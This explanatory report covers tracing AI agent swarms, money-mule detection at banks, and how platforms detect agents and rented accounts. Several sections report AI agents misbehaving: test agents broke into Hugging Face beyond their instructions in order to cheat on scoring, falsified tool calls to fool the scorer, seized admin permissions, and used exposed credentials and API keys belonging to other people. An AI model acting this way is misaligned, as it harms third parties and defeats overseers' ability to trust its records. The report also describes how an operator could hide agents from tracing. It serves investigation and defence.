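| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Yes |

Cable and colleagues based the two links on shared targets, tactics and timing. The connection with Data USA is clear from the names agents gave wiki pages, such as "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". The Australian attempt came during the wiki's busiest week and just before the halt. Timing alone would not have been enough, since the New Mexico attempt also came during the weeks when agents were posting on the wiki, and the researchers did not tie it directly to the swarm.

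Timing also helps explain why the wiki posts stopped. One technique appeared in thousands of the urlquery.net scans from mid-April, often aimed at the same data sources the wiki agents used. Its use collapsed on the same day as the wiki posts. The simultaneous drop on two unrelated websites suggests that someone stopped the agents at their source or that a single run ended. A moderator deleting pages on a German wiki could not have caused it, nor could a prankster active only on the wiki.

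The researchers had good evidence of agents on urlquery.net from March 6, when one tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and changed its approach each time it failed. Simpler attempts to reach some of the same sources date from November 2025, but the researchers were less sure that the same agents made them.

None of the three intrusion attempts appears to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful attempts by another route or through urlquery.net's private scans, which do not appear in the public record. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers thought this probably overlapped with the attempt they had found. If so, OpenAI's statement supports one of their two links, and the prime minister's description suggests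 that the more serious part may be missing from the public scans.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added reports of two failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. Some of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in much the same way. The researchers found no sign in these records that the agents had obtained non-public information.

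### Requests made with other people's keys

The agents also wanted crime figures from the FBI, whose statistics site gives programs access through API keys. Almost anyone can get a key, but the agents searched the open web for keys that other people had left exposed and used those instead. This came closer to pretending to be a particular person, which they had not needed to do on the wiki or urlquery.net. Nolan reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff traced one of the keys to an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub.

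The harm was small, because the agents were getting around limits on automated access to public statistics and did not enter a private FBI database. But a log organised by key would attribute each request to the person who had registered the key, and that person may not have known it was exposed.

An investigator who questioned the owner of an exposed key would probably learn nothing about the operator, because the owner has never dealt with the person using it. A seller who rents out her login can at least hand over payment details and a chat nickname. It would still help to establish that the key was public, so anyone could have made the requests, and that the requests came from unfamiliar addresses or in implausible numbers. An innocent owner might need that evidence to defend herself.

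Outsiders could identify the pattern in this case because the agents also left a record in the website visit statistics that Vanderbilt University publishes. DeGraff found that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Those requests put the agents' FBI queries, along with one user's key, into the public log. Without that log, an outsider would have had little reason to connect the key's owner with a swarm of AI agents.

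The agents that broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in July left misleading trails of the same kind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and passed them to the others. The agents also reached the internet through a computing environment that an unwitting customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. Someone tracing the intrusion from outside might therefore have first identified the owner of the credentials or Modal's customer, both of them victims.

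### What investigators saw inside OpenAI

METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spend six days on its premises studying the Hugging Face attack. The attack began during tests in which agents had to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

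The visitors received more than 70,000 of those messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript records an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. The investigators could therefore trace a message to the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the matching actions in the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

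The investigators could attribute activity to individual running copies of an agent, which was far more precise than anything anyone had managed with the wiki. They could also identify the models. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

The transcripts also contained the agents' instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw. The attack on Hugging Face therefore went beyond what OpenAI had asked for, although some agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents attacked mainly to learn how the tests were scored so that they could cheat. Hugging Face's own logs could have shown the break-in in detail without revealing the agents' instructions or motives.

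OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, however. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer. The investigators could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though METR stated that the report noted any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators in had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

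The opening date excluded the entire main wiki episode, which had ended four days earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI kept the episode from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said it chose the date because June 26 was when a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that the agents later used as a message board. METR could not check this explanation under its terms. Three investigators with access to OpenAI's records published their report on August 26 without mentioning the wiki. Four outsiders revealed the episode nine days later using public data.

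The inside records were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to mislead human investigators. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. METR searched the transcripts largely with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the search missed some falsified calls that the investigators already knew about.

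Many transcripts also had short gaps. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages to any important extent. Fraud investigators seldom have to worry about altered records with money mules, because a mule who lies about a transfer normally cannot change the bank's record of it.

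OpenAI had the records but seems not to have looked at them in time. According to collusion.wiki's timeline, a security alert flagged unusual network activity on June 27, and staff traced it to evaluations and decided not to stop the run. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### What a more careful operator would leave behind

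The two kinds of evidence answer different questions, and some answers were available only from OpenAI.

| Question | Public traces | OpenAI's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Did the same group of agents visit two websites? | Often, if wording, targets and dates match | Yes, if someone searches for it |
| Which company ran the agents? | A strong inference for the wiki; unknown for many other sites | Yes |
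| Which model did each agent run on? | No | Yes |
| Had anyone told the agents to do it? | No, only hints in what they posted | Yes, from the prompts |
| Why did the agents do it? | Partly, from messages to one another | Better, from their recorded reasoning |

Even the right-hand column is more complete than it would be in most cases of this kind. OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, so it held the records for the last two links in the chain. In the headphone example, a reseller stood between the provider and the operator.

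Unlike OpenAI's agents, the operator in that example also had reasons to hide. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* points out that the agents made no secret of their affiliation. A careful operator would give his agents ordinary names, spread their traffic over rented home connections, and let them communicate on a private server. He would also avoid visiting the affected site from his office network the day before switching them off. Each of these steps removes one of the clues that led to OpenAI, and none needs much skill. Some agents already remove evidence without an operator's help. Smalley's (2026) *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security examined agent activity aimed at 55 websites and found attempts to create accounts, requests sent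 through third-party services, and tactics for erasing records.

Shared targets and timing are harder to disguise, because they follow from what the operator wants. An agent selling nonexistent headphones has to keep finding buyers, and agents that need the same statistics will keep requesting them from the same places. An operator can space out the requests and vary the wording, but that makes the agents slower. These patterns can show that several accounts belong together even when every name on them is false, but they can't show who the operator is.

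The 2026 cases probably make tracing look easier than it is. Researchers found the wiki because it kept old edits and published its visitors' addresses, and the urlquery.net activity because many of the scans were public. Neither search would have found swarms that used private channels. Axios also reported on September 10 that volunteers had not yet traced most of the newly found sites to any company.

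## How do banks find money mule accounts, and what do they miss?

The researchers who traced the wiki agents had only the records that strangers had left public. A bank has much better records of its own accounts, which show who opened each one and every payment in or out. It still misses many mule accounts, because each payment can look ordinary and the money often goes on to another bank, whose records the first bank can't see.

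### Checks when an account opens

Before opening an account, a bank checks the applicant's documents and may also search for their name in a shared database of fraud cases. In the UK, the main one is the National Fraud Database. The FCA found that firms assessed applicants with a record there individually rather than refusing them automatically. India is building a similar registry. *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI* (Saha, 2026) reports that six banks had connected to it by June and that a match at sign-up can lead to extra checks.

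A database can only flag people who already have a record, so a first-time mule with genuine documents, like the student in the earlier example, passes. The checks also depend on honest staff. According to an Indian government reply to parliament reproduced by TaxGuru, police in Surat arrested eight current and former RBL Bank employees in July 2025 for allegedly helping to source mule accounts in return for money.

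Many mules also open their accounts long before any recruiter contacts them. Westmore and Owen (2025) analysed data on known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank for *Following the Fraud*, a study for the British think tank RUSI funded by the bank's parent company. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. Older accounts may make up a smaller share of mule accounts at newer digital banks. At Lloyds, even perfect checks at opening would probably have missed many of these people, who may have had no criminal plans at the time.

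### Signs that appear later

If the student in the earlier example had told her bank at sign-up that she expected to earn £7,000 a year, a single deposit of £6,000 should have stood out. The FCA found cases in which customers received deposits close to or above their stated annual income soon after opening an account, but the firm learned of the fraud from someone else. Other firms had never recorded an expected income, so they had nothing to compare deposits against.

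Money leaving an account quickly is another sign. In the Lloyds data, nearly 28% of the money that reached mule accounts left within 15 minutes, and a further 25% within the hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. But the data covers only accounts that Lloyds had already identified. If the bank found some of them because the money left quickly, the figures will overstate how fast mules usually move it.

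Many honest people also empty their accounts quickly, for example by paying rent on payday. To tell them apart from mules, banks have traditionally used rules, such as an alert for anyone who pays more than a set number of new recipients in a week. A high limit misses mules who are careful to stay under it, but lowering it gives staff more alerts than they can read.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC replaced single rules with a statistical model that combines 280 measurements of each customer. Some compare money in with money out. Others compare the past week's activity with the past 180 days, so a sudden burst stands out even if the amounts are modest.

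The customer's age influenced the model's risk score more than any other single measurement, and older customers scored as riskier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment. The pattern could also arise because the model learned from past cases investigated by police and bank staff, who may have investigated more older people. Either way, an innocent 70-year-old is closer to triggering an alert than a 30-year-old who makes the same payments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of discrimination and call for regular review of how the model uses age and geography.

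A bank may also record which phone or computer a customer uses. If one phone logs in to the accounts of five unrelated customers, one person may control all five. When Simon sold his business account, the buyers' first login probably came from a device the bank had never seen, but so does a customer's first login from a new phone. OCBC's model includes 16 measurements of devices, sessions and channels, but the study's only examples are counts of the different channels a customer uses for transactions, so it offers little evidence on how well device records identify a borrowed login.

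### Linking accounts through payments and shared details

The signs described so far come from one account at one bank. Some UK firms also use a commercial tool that traces the proceeds of fraud across Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. In the earlier example, once the retired man reported losing his £6,000 to fraud, the tool could trace it to the student, trace her £5,700 to the second mule, and alert both mules' banks. Firms told the FCA that they do not treat such an alert as proof by itself.

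Two mules who have never paid each other can still be connected by a shared address or by payments to the same person. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) tested how much these connections help detect mules. It used five years of retail banking data, up to July 2025, released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of India's central bank. After some exclusions, the study had 94,063 accounts, of which investigators had confirmed 2,488 as mules.

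Ahmad and Deodhar turned the bank records into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each account, transaction, customer, branch, address, postcode and payment counterparty is a point, and two points are linked if one record refers to the other. Two accounts registered at the same address are therefore two steps apart. The model scores an account by combining information from everything within three steps of it, which can include the activity of another account at the same address or other payments to the same counterparty.

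For each mule, the model could use only transactions up to the day before investigators flagged the account. Ahmad and Deodhar also removed columns such as the date of a freeze, which would have revealed which accounts were mules. They trained the model on 70% of the accounts, used 15% to choose the score that triggers an alert, and tested it on the remaining 15%. The test set had 14,110 accounts, including 373 mules.

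Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are mules, and recall is the share of mules that the detector flags. The table compares the graph model with RelGNN, a stronger graph design, and with two standard models, XGBoost and LightGBM. The standard models received a summary of each account's own history but not the links.

| Model | Mules found, of 373 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Mules in the 100 highest-scoring accounts |
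|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's graph model | 337 | 68 | 83.2% | 90.3% | 92 |
| RelGNN | 295 | 76 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 96 |
| XGBoost | 236 | 88 | 72.8% | 63.3% | 99 |
| LightGBM | 222 | 58 | 79.3% | 59.5% | 98 |

If a bank can investigate only 100 accounts, XGBoost is the best choice, since 99 of its top 100 were mules. The graph model does better further down the list, among mules whose own payments are less obviously strange. It found 115 more mules than LightGBM, with only ten more false alarms. But part of this advantage may come from how much data the model could use. When Ahmad and Deodhar let it sample fewer neighbours, most of its lead in overall ranking disappeared.

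Innocent accounts had no flagging date, so the study scored them as of an arbitrary one, the day before each account's last transaction. The model might have learned to detect that choice of date as well as real differences in behaviour.

All accounts that aren't confirmed mules are labelled innocent in the data. If a ring of mules has never been caught, the model learns to treat its behaviour as normal. Nobody knows how many mules the investigators missed, so some of the 68 false alarms may be real mules, and the true recall may be well below 90%.

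### Why most alerts can be wrong

Mules made up 2.6% of the accounts in that study, but they are probably rarer among a bank's ordinary customers. Ahmad and Deodhar mention earlier work at a Norwegian bank where the figure was well under 1%. This rarity matters because even a low error rate produces many false positives when applied to millions of innocent people.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A group of banks has 10 million accounts, and 0.3% of them, or 30,000, belong to mules. The banks' detector catches 80% of the mule accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

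| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Other customers | 99,700 | 9,870,300 | 9,970,000 |
| All accounts | 123,700 | 9,876,300 | 10,000,000 |

Only 24,000 of the 123,700 flags, or about 19%, are correct, even though the detector wrongly flags just 1% of innocent customers. Cutting that false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 71%.

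Ahmad and Deodhar's model had a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. If that rate and its recall held in a population with 0.3% mules, its precision would fall from 83% to about 35%. Mules may be far rarer than that. *Financial Mule Detection*, an Ashoka University project with a large Indian bank, reports that true positives make up less than 0.0035%. If that is the share of accounts that are mules, only about one in 360 flags from the detector in the example would be correct.

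OCBC avoids most of this problem by investigating only the highest-scoring cases. Its model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts can investigate about 100. In a test on four weeks from December 2025, the model had a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.816. Zhang and colleagues ran that test on cases the bank had reviewed, so the recall figure leaves out any mule whose case nobody opened.

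The results from live use are more informative about precision. Analysts confirmed 89% of the new model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% for the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That implies about 269 confirmed mules a month, up from about 129. The comparison covers one month at one bank. The analysts also read a language model's explanations of why each account looked suspicious. Zhang and colleagues recognise that these explanations could influence the analysts' judgement, which might make them more likely to confirm an alert.

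A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and can leave the customer unable to use their money. In November 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued rules on when banks may stop money leaving a suspicious account. Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026) reports that banks must limit wrongful flags, tell the account holder promptly, and keep records of the reasons for five years. Under the rules, which take effect by July 2027, one suspicious transaction does not automatically make the whole account "highly suspicious".

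### MuleHunter.AI's missing error rates

India also has one of the largest known deployments of a mule detector. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub announced MuleHunter.AI in December 2024, after studying 19 kinds of behaviour associated with mules. According to RBI's *Annual Report* (2026), the tool estimates the probability that each account is a mule and was running at 26 banks by the end of March 2026. Each bank decides what to do about a high score.

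In November 2025 the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said MuleHunter.ai was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month and had "a good success rate", but he gave no figure for that rate (Free Press Journal, *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month*, 2025). RBIH, which developed the tool, criticises older rules for their many false positives and promises higher accuracy, also without giving figures (RBIH, *MuleHunter.ai*).

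Without the missing number, we can't tell how many of the 20,000 accounts belong to mules. If Malhotra was counting flagged accounts, and the flags are right as often as in the illustrative example, about 3,900 do. If the flags are right as often as OCBC's alerts, 17,800 do. Malhotra may instead have been counting only accounts that banks had already confirmed as mule accounts.

MediaNama (2025) filed a freedom-of-information request for the number of accounts that banks had identified or acted on through the tool. The RBI refused, saying that it held the information in confidence for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests. Its governor had given the monthly total in public only weeks earlier.

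That total is hard to reconcile with an earlier figure. Deccan Herald's *Banks to use AI based system to detect 'mule' accounts* (2025) reported that a pilot at one state-owned bank had identified and blocked 1.3 million accounts. At 20,000 a month, all the participating banks together would need more than five years to reach that number. The pilot may have worked through a backlog or used a much looser definition of a mule account, but without error rates, outsiders can't tell how many of the blocked accounts belonged to innocent people. Ahmad and Deodhar's results don't settle this, because they used data from the same hub but tested their own model.

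### Why banks share only some of what they find

After a bank closes a mule's account, the mule can apply to another bank. The National Fraud Database exists partly to warn that next bank. Yet the 25 UK firms in the FCA's count had reported to it only 37% of the 194,084 mules they removed, leaving out about 122,000. One firm reported 6% of its mules, while some reported more than 66%.

Part of the gap exists because a firm may report a customer to the database only if it has evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. The case of the student who believed her payments job was real would not meet that standard, even if her bank was right to close the account. Some of the 122,000 people therefore did not belong in the database, and a reporting rate of 100% would suggest that firms were reporting customers without the required evidence.

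Proving what a customer knew can also require information from the bank that sent the money, and some banks answered such requests late or not at all. Because firms can file only confirmed cases, they can't use the database to warn others about a suspected mule. Some firms share suspicions through other databases on a more limited basis.

The standard of proof is only part of the reason firms don't file. The FCA reviewed a sample of cases in which firms had closed a mule's account without filing, and thought the evidence was good enough to file in nearly a third of them. Some firms had policies against reporting whole categories of cases, such as those involving attempted fraud, small losses or customers of certain ages. A few searched the database to protect themselves but never added a case.

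Firms also made poor use of the records that others had filed. Only one firm checked customers against the database in real time after opening their accounts. Most of the others failed to notice when another firm filed a new fraud record on an existing customer. One record went unnoticed for more than two years.

India's new rules define a mule account as one that someone uses on another person's behalf to receive or pass on criminal money, "knowingly or unknowingly". A bank can therefore call an account a mule account without deciding whether its holder is guilty. That makes information easier to share, but it could also subject an unwitting mule to extra checks at every bank that uses the registry.

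### Where mule money goes next

A transfer to a second mule is the easiest to trace, but mules also move money out in other ways. Westmore and Owen examined £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds between June 17 and August 11, 2024. Faster Payments carried 57% of it, in transfers averaging £532. Debit cards accounted for nearly a fifth, and a tenth went out as cash, which breaks the electronic trail.

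Much of the card spending went on food, drink and taxis, so mules may have been spending some of their own share. But the largest recipient of card payments was an international money-transfer business, and the third largest was a cryptocurrency exchange. Lloyds staff told the researchers they expected card use to grow as banks tightened controls on transfers.

Three digital firms received 38% of the money that left by Faster Payments, and one of them received 20%. Figures from the UK's payments regulator show a similar pattern across the industry. Firms outside the 14 largest banking groups made just over 8% of Faster Payments in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. Experts interviewed by Westmore and Owen blamed weak checks at firms trying to grow quickly.

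Some of the Lloyds money also went to banking-as-a-service providers, which let other companies offer accounts under their own brands. The provider holds the banking licence but deals with customers through those companies. A company that sells AI model access through resellers is in much the same position.

In this data, Lloyds could see which firm received a transfer but not what the recipient did with the money next. Westmore and Owen think reconstructing the full path of a single fraud is likely to be almost impossible, and they recommend that banks, small payment firms and cryptocurrency companies combine their records.

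The UK's payment-tracing tool can already follow some of those later steps, but firms often ignored its alerts. Most investigated alerts about first-generation mules but responded less to alerts about later generations, even when there were clear warning signs. Some acted only above a certain transaction value, and a recruiter could stay below it by splitting the money into smaller transfers. Some firms also refused to file later-generation mules in the National Fraud Database. Ahmad and Deodhar also mention an Indian government registry that has circulated more than two million mule accounts, all first-layer, to participating institutions.

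Banks may have good reason to start with the first account, since it has the clearest connection to a victim. But recruiters can replace first-generation mules, and the second account might receive money from dozens of them.

The faster the money moves, the harder it is to reach the later accounts. If half of it leaves within an hour, investigators who start the next morning will mostly find empty accounts. India plans to give banks a risk score for each digital payment while it is happening. Saha reports that a bank could let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one and check a high-risk one further. The delay would give the bank time to act before the money moves on, but innocent customers would have to wait too.

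### Lessons that don't depend on money

A platform often has no deposits to compare with a stated income and no balance that empties within minutes, so it would need other signs to recognise an agent using someone else's account. Three lessons from banks still apply.

The first is to keep watching accounts after they open. The woman in the earlier example who rented out her marketplace login had passed her identity check long before, and the operator was paying partly for her good reviews. A marketplace that checks sellers only when they join would miss her for the same reason banks miss mules with old accounts. Repeating the identity check might not help either, because she could pass it again and hand the login back.

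Platforms also need to share what they find. The UK database shows how easily sharing fails when a report requires proof of what someone knew. A marketplace could tell other platforms that an account was used for fraud, and which device or payout account was involved, without accusing the seller of taking part. It would still need a way to correct mistakes, since a wrong report could get an innocent person excluded from several platforms at once.

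Finally, investigators should follow the chain past the first account. Banks can trace where money went next through transfer records, but two rented seller accounts may never interact, so the marketplace would have to look for details they share, as Ahmad and Deodhar's model does with addresses and counterparties. In the headphone example, the obvious place to start is the money mule's bank account that received the $3,600. If other sellers are also paid through that account, the operator probably has more than one shop.

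## How can a platform tell that an agent or a hidden operator is behind an account?

A platform has to find out separately whether software is acting, whether the person in control of an account has changed, and whether several accounts share one controller. For example, a shared payout account can suggest that one operator runs several shops, but it doesn't show whether he writes the listings himself or uses an agent, or when he took over from the registered sellers.

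Whether software operates an account, whether someone other than its owner controls it, and whether one person controls many accounts are separate questions. A seller who lets an approved agent answer buyers at night is using software, but she still controls her shop. If she rents her login to a man who types every message himself, he controls the shop and no agent is involved. An accountant who manages 20 clients' shops with their permission controls many accounts openly.

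| Signal | Software acting? | Control changed? | Shared controller? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Machine speed or a fixed schedule | Activity at hours the holder never kept | Accounts act within seconds of each other | Software can add delays; honest sellers schedule posts |
| Device and browser | Traces of automation tools | A computer new to the account | One device logs in to many accounts | People replace phones; families share them |
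| Network | Traffic from a data centre | A new country or internet provider | Many accounts use the same addresses | Offices share addresses; proxies hide them |
| Payment method | Little help | A new card or payout account | One card pays for many accounts | A lender may keep the payments in her own name |
| Language | Weak, since people also write with AI | A sudden change of style | The same phrases on many accounts | A model can vary its wording |
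| Task pattern | The same steps in the same order | Used radios give way to new headphones | Accounts pursue one narrow goal | Businesses change; strangers can want the same thing |

### Agents without names and impostors with them

The simplest way to find agents is to require them to identify themselves, as Amazon's seller agreement does, but few do so in a way that a site can check. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate from July to September 2026. Many sites also do little to block automated visitors. In a test by DataDome, which sells bot protection, 65.3% of 21,491 websites let in all ten automated test visitors, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

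Attackers can also copy a trusted agent's name. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots while searching websites for private keys and other secrets.

In October, the security company Cequence found a much busier impostor. Software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times in one week, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is called credential stuffing. The impostor made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

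A marketplace could not have blocked the attackers by this agent's name without also turning away real customers' assistants. The behaviour was easier to judge, because a real customer's assistant would not fail to sign in 414,210 times.

Cequence also found a real agent passing as an ordinary desktop browser. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom carrier's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts.

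The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt a new browser version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. People don't all update their browsers that quickly, so one company was probably updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud.

Cequence, the source of these findings, sells bot management on the same site where it published *AI Agent Impersonation*, its earlier post about the scanner with 32 names. According to SecurityBrief, another Cequence product, Intent Graph, learns how legitimate users move through an application and looks for behavior that differs. Cequence therefore has a commercial interest in advising platforms to judge visitors by what they do.

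That matters most for its claim that conventional bot scores miss a lot. At one consumer brand, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional detection. But the same kind of analysis seems to have been used to decide which attempts were unauthorised, and Pogorelec doesn't say how many genuine customers were blocked by mistake. The sudden browser update is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Cequence's scoring.

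### Identifying agents by how they behave

In 2026, several research groups tested whether behaviour can reveal an agent that does not identify itself. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

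Browser details did little to distinguish agents that used the same browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement were much more distinctive. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, some repeatedly deleted and retyped words, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier (a model that sorts visitors into types) used these differences to detect all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one.

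Cloudflare had the harder job because the researchers had trained their classifier on those seven agents, while a commercial filter has to handle unfamiliar agents without blocking paying customers. The human visitors were also all undergraduates at one university. A classifier trained on students could mistake someone who uses a password manager or a screen reader for software, because that person may also paste text and jump between fields.

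Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also measured the timing of requests and the way each visitor's software set up its connection. On their own test site, a classifier using these signals together distinguished among people, older web crawlers and six types of agent with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was just over 60%. A platform would have to rely on that weaker result to stop an agent before it does anything.

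Three of Kang and colleagues' six agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, but the classifier could still tell them apart, so it must have detected differences in their scaffolding, the code around the model.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) tried to identify which model was behind an agent while keeping the scaffolding the same. The researchers had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, and recorded only their actions on each page and the pauses between them. F1 scores for identifying a model ranged from 96% for the easiest on one set of tasks to 45% for the hardest on another. Guessing would have scored about 7%.

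Identification improved with more recorded events, with average F1 rising from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on examples with delays. Its performance fell almost to chance when they tested it on agents with different scaffolding, but training on both kinds of scaffolding brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

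The classifier was also unreliable at detecting models it had not been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored above 0.60 for most models but only 0.38 for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of shopping tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite had been the easiest model to identify when the training data included examples of it.

Chocron and colleagues found that a platform normally can't tell which model provider to contact, but it could use this method to decide. The provider would still have to find the customer among everyone using that model. An operator's custom scaffolding might also be unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

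None of these experiments tested agents mixed with ordinary visitors in realistic proportions. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) found that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors to sites using Packer's detection service. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of other visitors would raise about five false alarms for every agent. Banks have the same difficulty with money mules. Packer could count only the agents that the service recognised, so the true share may be higher.

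### Why a permitted assistant can look like an attacker

Even when a detector correctly identifies software in a customer's account, the customer may have asked it to be there. Her shopping assistant might log in from an unfamiliar computer in a data centre, go straight to one product and pay within seconds, and a thief's agent might do the same. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) likewise describes a shopping assistant and an automated fraud operation as behaving the same way but with different intent.

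Some assistants do things that security software is designed to detect. Sophos, a security company, examined an agent that had decrypted saved browser credentials to automate a browsing session, which set off a rule meant to stop credential theft. The analysts judged the agent almost certainly benign but thought the rule should have fired.

Other assistants never open a browser. Cequence (2026) describes agents that send requests directly to a company's servers with valid logins, often over home internet connections. Wang and colleagues' method would have nothing to measure, because it relies on a web page recording mouse movements and typing. The platform can still see the order and timing of requests, but these may look much like those from an attacker's script.

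The telecom carrier let the unnamed agent continue under monitoring, and more than 270,000 of its transactions were scored as automated but not malicious. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits in October, Cequence found that 85% only read pages or compared products. Checking all of those visitors would mostly inconvenience people shopping for phones. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. A thief without the account holder's phone might fail such a check, but a holder who is paid to lend the account can pass on the verification code.

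### When an account changes hands

A platform can spot a rented or stolen account by comparing its current activity with its past activity. In the headphone example, the shop switched from selling second-hand electronics to listing dozens of similar headphones, began answering messages at any hour, and sent its earnings to a different bank account. The operator probably also logged in from a device and a network the marketplace had never seen. Each change has innocent explanations, but a new payout account together with a new device and new stock would justify asking the account holder a few questions before the next payment.

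Browsing habits might provide another clue. Crichton and others, cited by Kang and colleagues, studied more than 150,000 people over two years and found that their habits were distinctive and changed slowly. Together with browser details, those habits identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 of 0.869. A sudden break in such a pattern could mean somebody else has the password. But recognising a person is a different task from detecting a rented account, and this method would require a platform to keep a detailed behavioural profile of every honest customer.

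The comparison fails if the account has no history of genuine use. When a broker opens an account to rent it out, the operator may be the only person who ever uses it. Some agents also cause no change in device or network. Perplexity's Assistant, for example, worked through the customer's own computer.

Honest use of agents makes these signals less reliable. When a seller starts using an AI assistant to answer customer messages, her account's active hours, writing style and apparent location may all change at once, even though she is still in charge. A platform that has already approved the assistant could allow for this. Otherwise, the change will look much as if she had rented out her account.

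### Anthropic's 24,000 fraudulent accounts

A platform may spot a large network of accounts more easily by comparing the accounts with each other. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using a network of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

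Anthropic said the companies were doing this for distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service. It also did not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from proxy services that resell access to AI models.

The total averages out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Individual requests could look ordinary too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

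| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic noticed | How it named the company |
|---|---|---|---|
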